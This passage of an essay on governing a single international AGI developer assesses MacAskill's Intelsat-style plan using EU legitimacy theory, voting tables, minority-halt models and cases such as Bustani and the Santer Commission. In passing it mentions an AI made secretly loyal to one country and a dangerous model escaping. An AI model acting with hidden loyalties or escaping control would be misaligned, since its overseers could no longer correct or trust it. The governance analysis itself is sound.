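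A single AI developer's decisions would range from technical regulation to redistribution. Testing whether a model helps people make a pathogen is close to enforcing a product standard. Deciding how fast to develop AI is more like setting interest rates, where the temptation to take short-term gains is a reason for independence. Decisions about who gets access, at what price, and who receives the profits are redistributive. So is much of the model specification, since a rule about whose instructions the system follows will favor some people over others. Majone's argument therefore supports an independent safety authority with the power to stop a training run, but does little to justify leaving the other decisions to experts.

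### Would the EU's limits hold for an AI monopoly?

Moravcsik's defense depends on the limits listed above, and most of them look doubtful for a single AI developer.

A charter could limit the developer to one narrow task, but the systems it built would still be useful for nearly everything that the EU leaves to national governments, including defense, policing and education. Majone argues against judging a body with limited powers and resources by standards designed for an "omnicompetent state." By the same reasoning, the more areas of life the developer's systems affected, the stronger the case for holding it to those standards.

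The comparison of budgets is less clear. In his plan for Forethought, MacAskill estimates that on current trends the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. This is a little under 1% of the world's yearly output, so the developer's budget might be no larger relative to the world economy than the EU's is relative to its members' economies. But the EU's members control its main source of money, whereas the only seller of frontier AI might eventually fund itself from its own revenue. A small staff would also be less of a safeguard than it is in the EU. The EU has so few officials that it relies on national ones, while an organization with AGI could use it to do much of the work those national officials do.

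The founders could include as many vetoes as they wanted. In MacAskill's plan, the United States would have 52% of the votes and could settle ordinary questions alone, which no single country can do in the EU. The eight other founders would have only 15% between them. On major decisions, they would depend on the rule that counts founders by country, under which any four of the nine could block a proposal.

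Vetoes also protect people only when doing nothing is safe. When EU members cannot agree, existing laws usually stay in force, and Follesdal and Hix point out that even this outcome is not neutral, because the treaties already favor free markets. In an AI project, a deadlock could leave a dangerous system running. The charter would have to make work hard to start and easy to stop, for instance by requiring a supermajority to approve a training run but letting a minority halt it.

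The developer would fail two of Moravcsik's conditions almost by definition. Members could not opt out and build frontier AI in smaller groups, because the monopoly exists to prevent this. The developer would also have to keep its model weights and many of its methods secret, which would give it the kind of information monopoly that Moravcsik considers impossible in the EU.

Moravcsik's point about public indifference may not apply to an AI monopoly either. In most West European democracies, voters cared most about health care, education, law and order, pensions and taxation, none of which was primarily the EU's responsibility. Advanced AI could affect all five. People with elected governments would still have control through them, but Moravcsik relies on this control alongside the other limits and a directly elected European Parliament. The accountability of an AI monopoly would have to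 depend much more on elected governments.

### Are good results enough?

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf, in *Governing in Europe* (1999), distinguished between input legitimacy, which comes from letting people take part in decisions, and output legitimacy, which comes from good results. People accept being outvoted more readily when they share a strong common identity with the majority. Europeans' common identity is weak, so Scharpf thought the EU had to rely mainly on results. He was not sure the results were good enough, because the EU removes barriers to trade more easily than it agrees on social protection, and countries might compete by cutting welfare. Moravcsik answers that there is little evidence of such a race to the bottom.

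A single AI developer would depend even more on its results for its legitimacy, since humanity as a whole has a weaker common identity than Europe. Its supporters defend it mainly on the grounds that it would prevent disasters, but that is harder to judge than inflation, which voters notice fairly quickly. A developer could take unacceptable risks for years without an accident, so even a perfect record would be little evidence of safety. After a bad enough accident, it might be too late to correct anything.

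In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2024), the political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal argue that much writing on AI governance focuses only on achieving good outcomes and avoiding bad ones, and neglects how people reach decisions. In their view, political legitimacy requires a minimum of democracy, and much of today's global AI governance lacks properties it needs to be legitimate. They also think that handing certain kinds of decisions to AI systems would reduce legitimacy further.

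Erman and Furendal assume this democratic minimum, so their paper is unlikely to persuade someone who agrees with Majone. But if they are right that existing AI governance, most of which is voluntary, needs to meet it, then a body that could forbid everyone else to develop frontier AI would surely need to as well.

### The cosmopolitan case for global democracy

In *Democracy and the Global Order* (1995), the political theorist David Held made one of the best-known arguments that democracy must extend beyond the state. He argued that people should have a say in decisions that significantly affect them. National democracy satisfied this principle reasonably well as long as a country's own government made most of the decisions that mattered to its citizens. But trade, pollution and security now cross borders, so national governments no longer control many of the events that affect their voters.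 Held proposed stronger regional parliaments, cross-border referendums, courts that could enforce basic rights, and eventually a global assembly. States would continue to exist alongside these institutions.

A single AI developer fits Held's argument unusually well, because its decisions would affect everyone and no national electorate could control it. His supporters can answer Dahl that national publics formed partly around national parliaments, so the lack of a global public today does not prove that a global parliament would fail. However, national publics took generations to form, and many people who want a single developer expect AGI much sooner.

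### A standard without elections

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, look for something between Held's position and the view that the consent of states is enough. By legitimacy they mean the right to rule. They reject three simpler tests:

- **Consent of all states.** Many governments abuse their own citizens and have no legitimacy to pass on. Requiring every state's consent would also give tyrannies a veto.
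- **Consent of democratic states.** A weak country that would suffer badly by staying out does not really consent freely, and people who live outside democracies have no part in it. Buchanan and Keohane still presume that an institution without the continuing consent of democratic states is illegitimate.
- **Global democracy.** There is no worldwide political community, and no agreement that there should be a global government. A federation built from existing states would include many undemocratic ones.

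They propose three criteria instead. Minimal moral acceptability means the institution does not persist in violating the least controversial human rights. Comparative benefit means it achieves things that would otherwise be out of reach, and no feasible alternative would do significantly better. Institutional integrity means its conduct roughly matches its own rules and goals. They cite the UN's Oil-for-Food program as a failure of integrity. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein's circle, and UN overseers did not follow prescribed accountability procedures. An institution's claim to rule is stronger the more criteria it meets and the better it meets them.

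Outsiders often cannot tell whether an institution meets these criteria, so Buchanan and Keohane also require it to be open. The institution must publicly justify its most controversial policies and give critics the information they need to respond. Critics must also be able to challenge the terms of accountability, including whom the institution must answer to. They note that the World Bank has long been accountable to its largest donors, but this does not ensure that it considers the interests of the people its loans affect. An institution that persistently withholds the information outsiders need is presumed illegitimate for that reason alone.

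The comparative test would be easiest to apply before an AI monopoly existed, because afterwards there would be no working alternative to compare it with. The monopoly's founders would have to show that it would be significantly safer than alternatives such as several national projects under strict inspection. The openness test would conflict with secrecy from the start. Some secrets would be legitimate, but the developer would lose its claim to rule if it used them as a general excuse for withholding information.

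This standard is also probably not demanding enough. Buchanan and Keohane designed it for bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which generally have no coercive power. They contrast these with states, which traditionally claim a right to use force to keep others out of their domain. A single developer with the sole legal right to build frontier AI would make a similar claim, even if its members did the enforcing. Their three criteria are therefore better seen as a minimum for such a body than as a full test.

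### The case for a coalition of democracies

MacAskill and Hadshar's Forethought note on AGI and world government supports a different compromise. If the first AGI project might become a de facto world government, they think it would be better for a coalition of democratic countries to run it than for the whole world to do so.

The least controversial objection to global democracy is feasibility. Global democracy would require the United States to give up a lot of power, and pushing hard for it might lead the US to build AGI alone.

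They also argue that the long-term gains from including everyone may be quite small. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people adds eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one more. Group size matters to them because a wider group holds more diverse moral views. They add that most of the beings who matter morally have not been born yet, and that neither system would represent them.

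Their most controversial reason is that global democracy might increase the risk of authoritarian rule. They report that in a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people said rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country. In the countries most likely to join a multilateral AGI project, the figure was 31%.

These figures support only limited conclusions. An average over 24 countries depends heavily on whether it weights countries or people equally. The question was about respondents' own governments, and people who say they like strong leaders may not want one to control the world's most powerful technology. 31% is still a lot of people. If public support for strong leaders is a danger, a coalition of democracies would need protection against it too.

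MacAskill and Hadshar reject both one vote per country and one vote per person. The first would give about a hundred small countries at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States. Under the second, the fastest-growing country could take control after AGI, when countries might quickly increase their populations with digital citizens, or with artificial wombs and robots to raise the children. MacAskill and Hadshar therefore want weighted votes that stay fixed, though they acknowledge that fixed weights could become very disproportionate over time.

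MacAskill's more detailed plan allocates votes by investment, so votes are out of proportion to population from the start. The eight founders other than the United States have about 420 million people, compared with 340 million Americans, but would have less than a third as many votes as the United States. The need to secure American participation may justify this in practice, but that argument rests on bargaining power and does not show that the arrangement is democratic.

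### A reply on behalf of everyone else

The nine founding countries in MacAskill's proposal have about 9% of the world's people. He accepts that his project would be less legitimate than one led by the UN, but thinks it is more feasible and less likely to get stuck in the Security Council. People in the countries left out, who make up the other 91%, could answer this argument with several good objections.

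Counting in orders of magnitude implies that giving women the vote mattered little, because it roughly doubled the electorate, which is less than a third of one order of magnitude. Almost nobody would accept that conclusion. The method measures how many moral viewpoints a system might contain, but people also want a vote to protect their own interests. Buchanan and Keohane warn that making an institution answer to democratic governments may harm the world's worst-off people, because those governments answer to their own citizens and democracies tend to be richer and more powerful.

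The case for excluding dictatorships also doesn't justify this list of founders. Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa hold competitive elections but aren't on it. MacAskill chose the founders for their intelligence-sharing ties and their role in making chips. Other countries could join by buying equity, but if the project cost $1 trillion, a stake large enough for a board seat would cost over $10 billion.

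Outsiders also could not simply decline to take part. The philosopher David Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, discusses whether equal votes are fair when some parties have more at stake. He sees an advantage in systems where states can choose whether to enter an agreement. An AI monopoly would largely remove this advantage, because a country that refused to stop frontier training would lose access to all AI-related trade. Giving more votes to those with more at stake would not clearly favor the biggest investors, because if the project might become a world government, everyone's basic security would be at stake.

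In MacAskill's plan, countries in good standing would share 10% of the equity, half of it divided equally and half by population. This is much better than nothing, but outsiders would depend on the board's goodwill to keep their share. Follesdal and Hix object to the same dependence in benevolent rule.

These arguments support giving people outside the coalition some protection that does not depend on their governments or on the board's approval. At a minimum, they would need enough information to judge the developer's conduct, an independent body required to hear their complaints, and a way to challenge their exclusion. The same arguments do not show that authoritarian governments should have votes, since a dictator's seat on the board would do little for the people he rules and might help him control them.

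## Could a council of member states control it?

Most of the proposals rely on a council of governments as the main check on a single AI developer. In theory, citizens would control the developer through a chain of delegation. They elect a government, the government sends a representative to the council, and the council instructs the developer's executive. MacAskill's plan adds another link, because a private company would build the AI under contract.

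Suppose a Canadian voter objects to a training run. She would have to care about it more than about health care or taxes, and enough other Canadians would have to agree with her to change their government's position. The government would then instruct its representative, who might hold about 2% of the votes in MacAskill's plan. The representative would have to persuade other countries, and by then the training run would probably have finished. People living under dictatorships could not start this process.

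### Why a council can lose control

Political scientists often analyze this as a principal-agent problem, in which a principal, such as a council, conditionally grants authority to an agent, such as a secretariat. *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations* (Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, 2006) applies the idea to international bodies. The agent may put in too little effort or pursue its own goals. States can limit this by writing detailed rules, demanding reports, choosing officials carefully, setting up bodies that check one another, and punishing disobedience.

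A council can instruct the developer only if enough of its members agree. Suppose it has nine members and needs six votes to give an instruction. If the director loosens the safety tests and four members like the change or don't care about it, the other five cannot reverse it. The more the members' interests differ, the easier it is for the director to find four who will not act. If the director instead needs the council's approval for each training run, the same disagreement makes that approval harder to get.

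Contributors to Hawkins and colleagues' volume suggest that effective delegation is not inherently harder to design internationally than within a country. This is plausible for many tasks, but a single AI developer would know far more about its work than most governments would.

Drawing on the sociologist Max Weber, Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore's *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999) argues that international bureaucracies have power because they control expertise and information and decide how to define problems. Others also defer to them more readily because they look neutral. An AI developer might likewise decide what counts as a dangerous capability and which tests would detect it. If the council saw only that a model had passed, it could have very little control over the developer even if it voted on every release.

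Barnett and Finnemore also describe how exceptions to a bureaucracy's rules can become routine. If the developer once skipped a test to meet a deadline and nothing went wrong, it might skip the test again. The council might never hear about it, because each decision would look too minor to report.

Intelsat, MacAskill's model, had a partial remedy. Its permanent treaty, signed in 1971 and published by the United Nations as *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), gave much of the management to a contractor for a transitional period. A secretary general had to keep the board fully informed about the contractor's performance but had no authority to supervise the contractor. The board also had to give any member the information that member needed to meet its own obligations. An AI charter could go further and let any member demand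 test results without first winning a vote, since the majority might not want to see them.

### The votes in "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill's plan, written for Forethought, gives 52% of the developer's equity to the United States, 15% to the eight other founders and 10% to countries in good standing, and leaves 23% for sale. Companies and individuals can buy these shares but get no votes, so the voting power of the United States depends partly on who the buyers are.

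The answer also depends on whether the 10% carries votes like other equity, which is unclear because the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only. Even India, the most populous country, would receive only about 1% from this pool, so almost no country could reach the threshold for a board seat through it. The original Intelsat let small members combine their shares and appoint a joint representative, and a similar rule would help here.

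The table shows the four possible outcomes if buyers take the whole 23%, everyone entitled to vote does so, and the board counts majorities among voting shares only.

| Who buys the 23% | Does the 10% vote? | US share of votes | US and all other founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Yes | 52% | 67% |
| Countries | No | 57.8% | 74.4% |
| Companies | Yes | 67.5% | 87% |
| Companies | No | 77.6% | 100% |

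If countries buy the 23% and the 10% votes, the United States and all the other founders together would have just over the two-thirds needed for a major decision. To pass one, the United States would have to bargain with nearly all the other founders or win over some of the buyers.

If companies buy the 23%, the United States has two-thirds of the votes by itself. It could then choose the contractor, release model weights and amend the treaty without any allies, unless a separate rule required two-thirds of the founders to agree. Under that rule, it would need the support of five other founders. The draft treaty omits the rule, so the board might not restrain the United States at all.

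This could happen without anyone planning it. MacAskill would sell the 23% in stages, so before the first sale the United States would hold 52 of the other 77 percentage points of equity, again 67.5%. The board would probably choose its contractor and set the first constraints on the model specification around this time. The United States would lose its two-thirds majority once countries had bought just over 1 percentage point of the equity, or just over 11 if the 10% does not vote. But the plan's list of major decisions does not mention how to divide sales between countries and companies, so the United States might be able to decide this by simple majority. If the project cost $1 trillion, the 23% would cost $230 billion, which the largest technology companies might raise more easily than most governments.

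The board could not discipline the United States in any of these cases, because enforcement is a major decision and everyone else together holds at most 48% of the votes. A director who kept the US government happy would therefore have little to fear from the other members. MacAskill's plan includes kill switches that every founding member's leaders could use, and these might still restrain the United States. However, he concedes in a footnote to Forethought's *My favourite version of an international AGI project* that the United States plausibly "wouldn't stand for this".

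### How the original Intelsat restrained its largest member

Intelsat's first voting rule would have closed this loophole. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began in 1964 with about 60% of the votes, and a cap on new members' shares guaranteed that it would keep a majority. But it could not take the most important decisions alone. The interim treaty (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, 1966) listed fourteen kinds of decision that needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's own votes. They included budgets, major contracts, the choice of satellites and even the fee for COMSAT, the American company that managed the system.

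The threshold rose and fell with the largest member's share, so the United States could not reach it alone, however the shareholding changed. If MacAskill's project used the same rule, the United States would need 12.5 points from other countries even if companies bought all the equity for sale.

Intelsat also had a way to break deadlocks. If the members had not agreed after 60 days on certain budgets, contracts or launches, the extra votes required fell from 12.5 points to 8.5. Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5, so the Europeans could not block these decisions forever. This seems sensible for buying satellites, but if the same rule applied to a dangerous training run, a powerful member could wait 60 days for the objectors' veto to weaken.

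Forethought reports that, in practice, the members made most decisions unanimously. The rule may have encouraged them to compromise, but the Europeans also had little choice. They had considered threatening to build a rival system but realized they lacked the technology. The record is therefore weak evidence of how well the rule would work in a serious conflict.

The permanent arrangements, which took effect in 1973, reduced American power further. Under the United Nations text, no governor could cast more than 40% of the votes. A substantive decision needed the support of either four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, regardless of how many votes they held. The United States could still block a decision under the first rule by itself, but it needed three other governors to block one under the second. An AI developer's charter could protect its largest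 member in the same way without giving it an absolute veto.

However, the United States had accepted early on that it would have to renegotiate. It expected its technological lead to shrink, so it gave up later influence in exchange for control over the first important choices. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to do this with AGI if it expects its dominance to grow.

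### Letting a minority stop the project

A 2026 proposal would create an international organization to control most advanced computing power, but would let a minority of member states, for example 30%, switch off dangerous AI projects even if the organization objected. The threshold is meant to be low enough that a coalition cannot protect its own dangerous project, but high enough that one or two states cannot abuse this power.

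Requiring fewer votes to stop a training run catches more dangerous runs but also halts more safe ones. Suppose nine equal members judge each run independently, and each member wrongly sees danger in 10% of safe runs and correctly sees it in half of dangerous ones. If any single member could stop a run, the council would halt almost every dangerous run but also 61% of safe ones. Requiring three votes would halt about 91% of dangerous runs and 5% of safe ones. Requiring five would halt half of dangerous runs and only about 0.1% of safe ones.

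The best rule depends on how common dangerous runs are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If one run in a hundred is dangerous, the three-vote rule is better than the five-vote rule as long as missing a dangerous run is at least 13 times as harmful as halting a safe one. That condition is easy to meet for a technology that might cause a catastrophe, especially if a halt lasts only a few weeks.

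Real members would not judge independently, though. Allies share intelligence, small countries often follow large ones, and all members may depend on the developer's own test results. The next table keeps each member's error rate the same but changes how closely their judgments match.

| How members judge | Three votes: safe runs halted | Three votes: dangerous runs halted | Five votes: safe runs halted | Five votes: dangerous runs halted |
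|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 5% | 91% | 0.1% | 50% |
| In three blocs of three | 27% | 88% | 3% | 50% |
| All from the same report | 10% | 50% | 10% | 50% |

Blocs make the three-vote rule much more prone to false alarms, because one mistaken bloc can halt a run by itself. If all nine members believe the same report, the number of votes required makes no difference. A right to stop the project is therefore much less useful if members have no separate sources of information.

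Members may also vote dishonestly. In the formal model in *International Cooperation, Information Transmission, and Delegation*, states misrepresent their preferences to pull a joint policy toward the outcome they want, and delegating to an international organization strengthens their incentive to do so. A government that wanted cheaper access to AI could claim to see a danger, then offer to drop its objection in return for a discount. One response would be to let a minority halt a run for 30 days but require a larger group to extend the halt. The charter would also have to prevent the same minority from calling repeated halts without new evidence.

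The charter would also need to specify how to count the minority. If MacAskill's project let holders of 30% of the equity stop a run, the United States could do it alone. The eight other founders and all the countries sharing the 10% could not, because together they would hold only 25%. If the rule instead required 30% of the founders, with one vote per country, any three of the nine could stop it.

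### The removal of José Bustani

A council also needs the power to dismiss the developer's director, who could otherwise ignore its instructions. But one powerful member can use dismissal for its own ends, as the United States did in 2002.

José Bustani, a Brazilian, became head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in 1997. In May 2000 the member states renewed his appointment by acclamation, for a term that would have lasted until May 2005. In February 2002 the United States asked him to resign, and later accused him of poor financial management, a lack of transparency and damaging staff morale. Bustani has since said that the United States wanted to remove him because he was trying to bring Iraq into the organization, which would have meant inspections there and complicated the case for war.

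The United States first tried to remove Bustani through the organization's Executive Council. According to the ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232* (2003), 17 members supported a motion calling on him to resign, 5 opposed it and 18 abstained. The motion failed because it needed two-thirds of all members. The United States then called a special session of the Conference, in which every member state has a seat. On 22 April the Conference dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

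Support for removing him was only slightly higher in the Conference than in the Council. About 43% of the governments taking part backed the United States in the Council in March, and 49% did so in the Conference in April. The main difference was that abstentions had the same effect as no votes in the Council but did not count in the Conference. Many governments were apparently unwilling either to support the dismissal or to oppose the United States openly. If an AI charter required two-thirds of all members to dismiss a director, a powerful state could not win just because others abstained.

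Bustani complained to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. His former employer argued that the dismissal was a political decision, which the tribunal had no power to review. The tribunal disagreed and set the dismissal aside in July 2003. It called the stated reasons "extremely vague", and held that letting states remove the head of an organization at will would leave officials open to political pressure. It thought grave misconduct might exceptionally justify dismissal, but only after the person had defended himself before an independent and impartial body.

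The tribunal awarded Bustani his lost pay and €50,000 in moral damages. He had not asked for his job back, so the ruling did not change who ran the organization. The tribunal did not decide whether the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions, as Bustani claimed, but it found that the Conference had acted at that country's "insistent request".

The tribunal's standard protects a director's independence, but it may be too strict for a body that builds dangerous technology. *Casenote: The Bustani Case Before the ILOAT* points out that the head of an international organization is more than an ordinary employee. Member states may need to remove someone whose judgment they no longer trust. Intelsat's permanent treaty let its board dismiss the director general "for cause". An AI charter could let a large majority suspend the director at once, put a deputy in charge, and require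 a fair hearing before the dismissal became final. MacAskill's plan does not list dismissing a director as a major decision, so the United States might be able to do it alone.

### Influence without a vote

A powerful state can often get its way before the council meets. The political scientist Randall Stone studied this at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), where the United States has about a sixth of the votes. In *Controlling Institutions* (2011), he argues that the IMF follows its formal rules most of the time, but the United States intervenes informally when it cares strongly about a particular borrower. The IMF's executive board rarely holds a formal vote, so much depends on what management proposes, and American officials can tell management their views beforehand.

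In an earlier study, *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa* (2004), Stone found that the IMF enforced its loan conditions less strictly on countries with influence over rich patrons. He measured this influence partly by how much American aid a country received and how it voted at the UN. These statistics cannot show what officials said in private, but they fit his account better than the idea that power depends only on formal votes.

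Stone thinks other countries tolerate this influence because the IMF would be much less useful without the United States. The United States has a reason not to interfere too often, since other members might leave or stop cooperating. It would have less reason to hold back in a single AI developer, because members that left would lose their supply of frontier AI. It could also threaten to leave and build AGI by itself. American officials would have many opportunities to influence the project informally, because half of the data centers in MacAskill's plan would be on American soil and the contractor would probably be an American company.

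### When a council serves one member

In Bustani's case, the United States used the organization's own procedures. The vote turned one government's demand into a decision of the whole membership, which was probably more useful to Washington than acting alone. One member can therefore use a council to capture an organization, even when the council's voting rules look fair.

The risk depends mainly on whether other members can safely say no. A country that relied on the United States for chips, military protection and access to AI might vote with it regardless of the merits. Secret ballots would make it harder to punish such a country, but would also hide its vote from its own citizens. A better option might be to guarantee each member's access to AI in the charter, so that nobody could threaten to remove it over a single vote.

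A council works best as a check when its members' interests conflict. If the developer tried to make its AI secretly loyal to one country, every other member would have a strong reason to object and would probably look for evidence of it. Members would have much less reason to object to a decision that benefited all of them at the expense of outsiders, such as cutting non-members' share of the profits. They might also welcome an AI system that helped governments monitor their own citizens. Because every member is a government, even a council that no member dominated could fail to protect people from a use of AI that suited all their governments.

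## Could a parliament or a citizens' assembly hold it to account?

A parliament, unlike a council of governments, would contain opposition parties, and some of their members might object to a use of AI that every government liked. The effect of their objections would depend on the assembly's powers. Some assemblies can dismiss an executive, while others control money, question officials or only give advice.

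### The assembly that could dismiss the High Authority

In 1952, six countries pooled their coal and steel industries under a High Authority, an executive somewhat like a single AI developer. It could give companies binding orders and raised its own money through a levy on coal and steel. A Common Assembly of 78 national parliamentarians supervised it, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *The European Parliament at 70* (2022).

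The *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (1951), archived by CVCE, lists the Assembly's powers. The High Authority had to publish a yearly report and answer every question from the Assembly or its members. The Assembly could censure the report by two-thirds of the votes cast, as long as those votes came from a majority of all members, which meant at least 40 of the 78. The whole High Authority then had to resign.

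The Assembly never used this power, which had some gaps. Governments chose the replacements, and the outgoing members would have handled current business until they were replaced. A similar arrangement at an AI developer would be dangerous, because a dismissed director might keep control of the model weights for weeks. The Assembly also couldn't dismiss the ministers on the council, so it could have done little if they were the source of the problem. The European University Institute's *The Fall of the Santer Commission (part 1)* points out that the European Parliament still has no such power over the EU's councils of governments.

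The Assembly became the European Parliament in 1962, and voters first elected it directly in 1979, 27 years after it gained the power of dismissal. Treaties in 1970 and 1975 gave it more control over the budget. Direct elections added no formal powers, and Parliament gained important legislative authority only in 1987, as the European Parliamentary Research Service notes in a survey of the Parliament's history. Since the 1990s, Parliament has also voted on each new Commission, now the EU's executive, and questioned every nominee in public.

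Members of the European Parliament asked for elections and powers separately because they feared governments would reject a package of both, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024). This gradual approach worked, but it took decades. An AI developer's assembly might not have that long, so it would need its main powers from the start.

### How the Santer Commission fell

The European Parliament has come closest to dismissing an executive once, in 1999, when the Commission under Jacques Santer resigned. It happened in the following steps:

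1. In March 1998, Parliament postponed its approval of the Commission's 1996 accounts, because the EU's Court of Auditors would not vouch for the legality of the payments.
2. On 9 December, Paul van Buitenen, an official in the Commission's financial control department, took his evidence of irregularities to Parliament. He gave the Greens a dossier that described widespread inefficiency and cursory fraud investigations, according to The Independent's *Sleaze row could ruin Santer's team*. The Greens released it and accidentally revealed his identity.
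3. The Commission told MEPs to back it or sack it. On 17 December they voted 270 to 225 against approving the accounts, as The Irish Times' *Commission faces censure motion on budget of '96* reported. The Commission suspended van Buitenen the next day.
4. On 14 January 1999, a censure motion failed by 232 votes to 293, with 27 abstentions, according to Tribune pour l'Europe's *Motion of censure* (1999), Parliament's own newsletter. MEPs instead voted to set up a committee of five independent experts.
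5. The experts reported on 15 March. The Committee of Independent Experts' *First report on allegations regarding fraud, mismanagement and nepotism* (1999) found no proof that any Commissioner had gained financially. But it concluded that Commissioners had lost control of their departments, and that it was hard to find anyone with "even the slightest sense of responsibility."
6. All 20 Commissioners resigned within hours rather than face another censure motion, according to Harding (1999), in *Wisemen focus on key reforms*.

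Parliament therefore forced the Commission out without winning a vote to dismiss it. The threat of dismissal became credible only after outsiders had established the facts.

Party loyalty had made MEPs reluctant to act earlier. EUI's *The Fall of the Santer Commission (part 2)* reports that the Socialists, the largest group, wanted to protect the Socialist Commissioners under attack. Their leader, Pauline Green, introduced a censure motion but wanted it to fail, so that it would serve as a vote of confidence in the Commission. German Christian Democrats, who had no Commissioner of their own, were readier to criticize. An assembly overseeing the AI developer might divide in the same way if its parties or countries had allies among the developer's managers.

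MEPs also had to dismiss either all the Commissioners or none, although most of the criticism concerned two of them, Edith Cresson and Manuel Marín. National governments lobbied hard for the pair, according to European Sources Online, and fewer than a quarter of MEPs voted to strip them of their powers. The Commission's president can now make an individual Commissioner resign, but Parliament still cannot. An AI charter could let an assembly dismiss individual managers.

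The experts' report contains some of the best evidence for adding a parliament to a council. The Court of Auditors had already described several of the problems clearly. Parliament and the council of national ministers shared control of the budget, but the experts found that only Parliament had properly considered the Court's warnings.

However, the case concerned money and favoritism, which MEPs could judge without much technical knowledge. They also had a leaked dossier, and it would be much harder to leak one from a facility with MAGIC's level of security. And the resignation came years after some of the misconduct. A response that slow would be too late if a dangerous model had already escaped.

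### The motions against von der Leyen

A tenth of MEPs, currently 72, can force a censure vote. To pass, a motion needs two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all 720 members (at least 361). Ursula von der Leyen's Commission survived four such votes between July 2025 and January 2026. The table compares them with the 1999 vote, and its last column leaves out abstentions.

| Date | Subject or sponsor | For | Against | Abstained | Share in favor |
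|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 January 1999 | Financial mismanagement | 232 | 293 | 27 | 44% |
| 10 July 2025 | Messages with Pfizer's head | 175 | 360 | 18 | 33% |
| 9 October 2025 | Patriots for Europe group | 179 | 378 | 37 | 32% |
| 9 October 2025 | The Left group | 133 | 383 | 78 | 26% |
| 22 January 2026 | Mercosur trade agreement | 165 | 390 | 10 | 30% |

The 2025 figures come from the European Parliament's *MEPs reject motion of censure against the European Commission* and *MEPs reject motions of censure against the European Commission*, and EUobserver reported the 2026 vote. All five motions would also have failed under a simple majority, so the two-thirds rule did not save the Commission. It survived because MEPs disliked the alternative more than the Commission, or distrusted the people proposing the motion.

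The July 2025 motion accused von der Leyen of hiding text messages she had sent to the head of Pfizer while negotiating vaccine contracts. Socialists and centrists complained about her leadership but mostly voted to keep her, according to TRT World's *Von der Leyen easily survives EU confidence vote*. DW's *EU's von der Leyen sails through no-confidence vote* (2025) reports that some also used the occasion to secure policy promises. Members can therefore win concessions even when a motion fails, but a promise about future policy doesn't resolve a complaint about hidden information. An AI developer might similarly offer cheaper access to members who were asking about safety.

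In January 2026, one argument against removing von der Leyen was that someone had to negotiate with President Trump. An AI developer could nearly always claim to be in the middle of something urgent. Germany's constitution avoids a gap in leadership by allowing parliament to remove a chancellor only by electing a successor, but people who agree that a leader should go may not agree on a replacement. For an AI developer, it may be better to name in advance a deputy who would keep existing systems running but could not start new training runs.

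A parliament may be able to impose a milder sanction even when it can't win a vote for dismissal. The day before the January vote, MEPs referred the Mercosur trade agreement to the EU's Court of Justice, according to Euronews (2026). An AI assembly could likewise have the right to refuse money for one training run or demand a second safety test. It would need control over the developer's spending as well as contributions, in case the developer funded itself from its own revenue.

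An assembly that can question officials also needs the power to make witnesses appear. In 2022 Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, declined to appear before the European Parliament's Covid committee, which could not compel him. In MacAskill's plan, a private contractor would build the AI, so an assembly that could summon only public officials might never hear from the people running the training.

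A duty to answer questions isn't enough either. Van Buitenen later became an MEP and asked 184 parliamentary questions, 81 of them about possible failings at the EU's new anti-fraud office. He claims in *The European Anti-Fraud Office... Ten Years later* (2009) that nearly all the answers were evasive and that the office wrote the replies about itself. He had a long dispute with the office, so his account may be one-sided. But an AI developer would have a similar opportunity to evade questions if nobody else could check its answers.

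### What turnout shows

Voters are supposed to control a parliament through elections, but many do not vote in European ones. The table shows EU-wide turnout at each election, rounded to the nearest percentage point.

| 1979 | 1984 | 1989 | 1994 | 1999 | 2004 | 2009 | 2014 | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 59% | 58% | 57% | 50% | 45% | 43% | 43% | 51% | 51% |

The Robert Schuman Foundation's *The Importance of Turnout* shows that turnout fell at every European Parliament election from 1979 to 2014. The Parliament gained more powers over the same period, but this alone evidently did not attract more voters. The EU was also admitting countries where fewer people vote, so the fall does not mean that the same people steadily lost interest. Turnout at the latest election was the highest since 1994, according to European Newsroom's *Voter turnout in European Parliament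 elections remains low* (2024), although almost half of eligible voters still did not vote.

Turnout is also an imperfect measure of control. The political scientists Karlheinz Reif and Hermann Schmitt argued in *Nine Second-Order National Elections* (1980) that people used the first European election largely to judge their own national governments. If this happened in a world election, the AI developer would learn little about what voters wanted from it, even if turnout were very high. Low turnout might matter less if members did their job well between elections, but voters would then be relying more on members' conscience than on their own power to vote them out.

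### Assemblies that can only advise

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organization separate from the EU, has a Parliamentary Assembly made up of national parliamentarians from its 46 member countries. It elects the organization's secretary general and the judges of the European Court of Human Rights, but it cannot force witnesses to give evidence or dismiss the Committee of Ministers, which makes most of the important decisions.

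Even so, the Assembly has exposed things governments wanted to hide. In 2006 and 2007, the Swiss senator Dick Marty reported to it that European governments had helped the CIA secretly hold and transport terrorism suspects. Poland and Romania denied hosting secret prisons, but the European Court of Human Rights later ruled against both. Marty relied partly on flight records and confidential sources. An assembly investigating an AI developer might find less outside evidence, because copying or altering a model creates no equivalent of a flight record.

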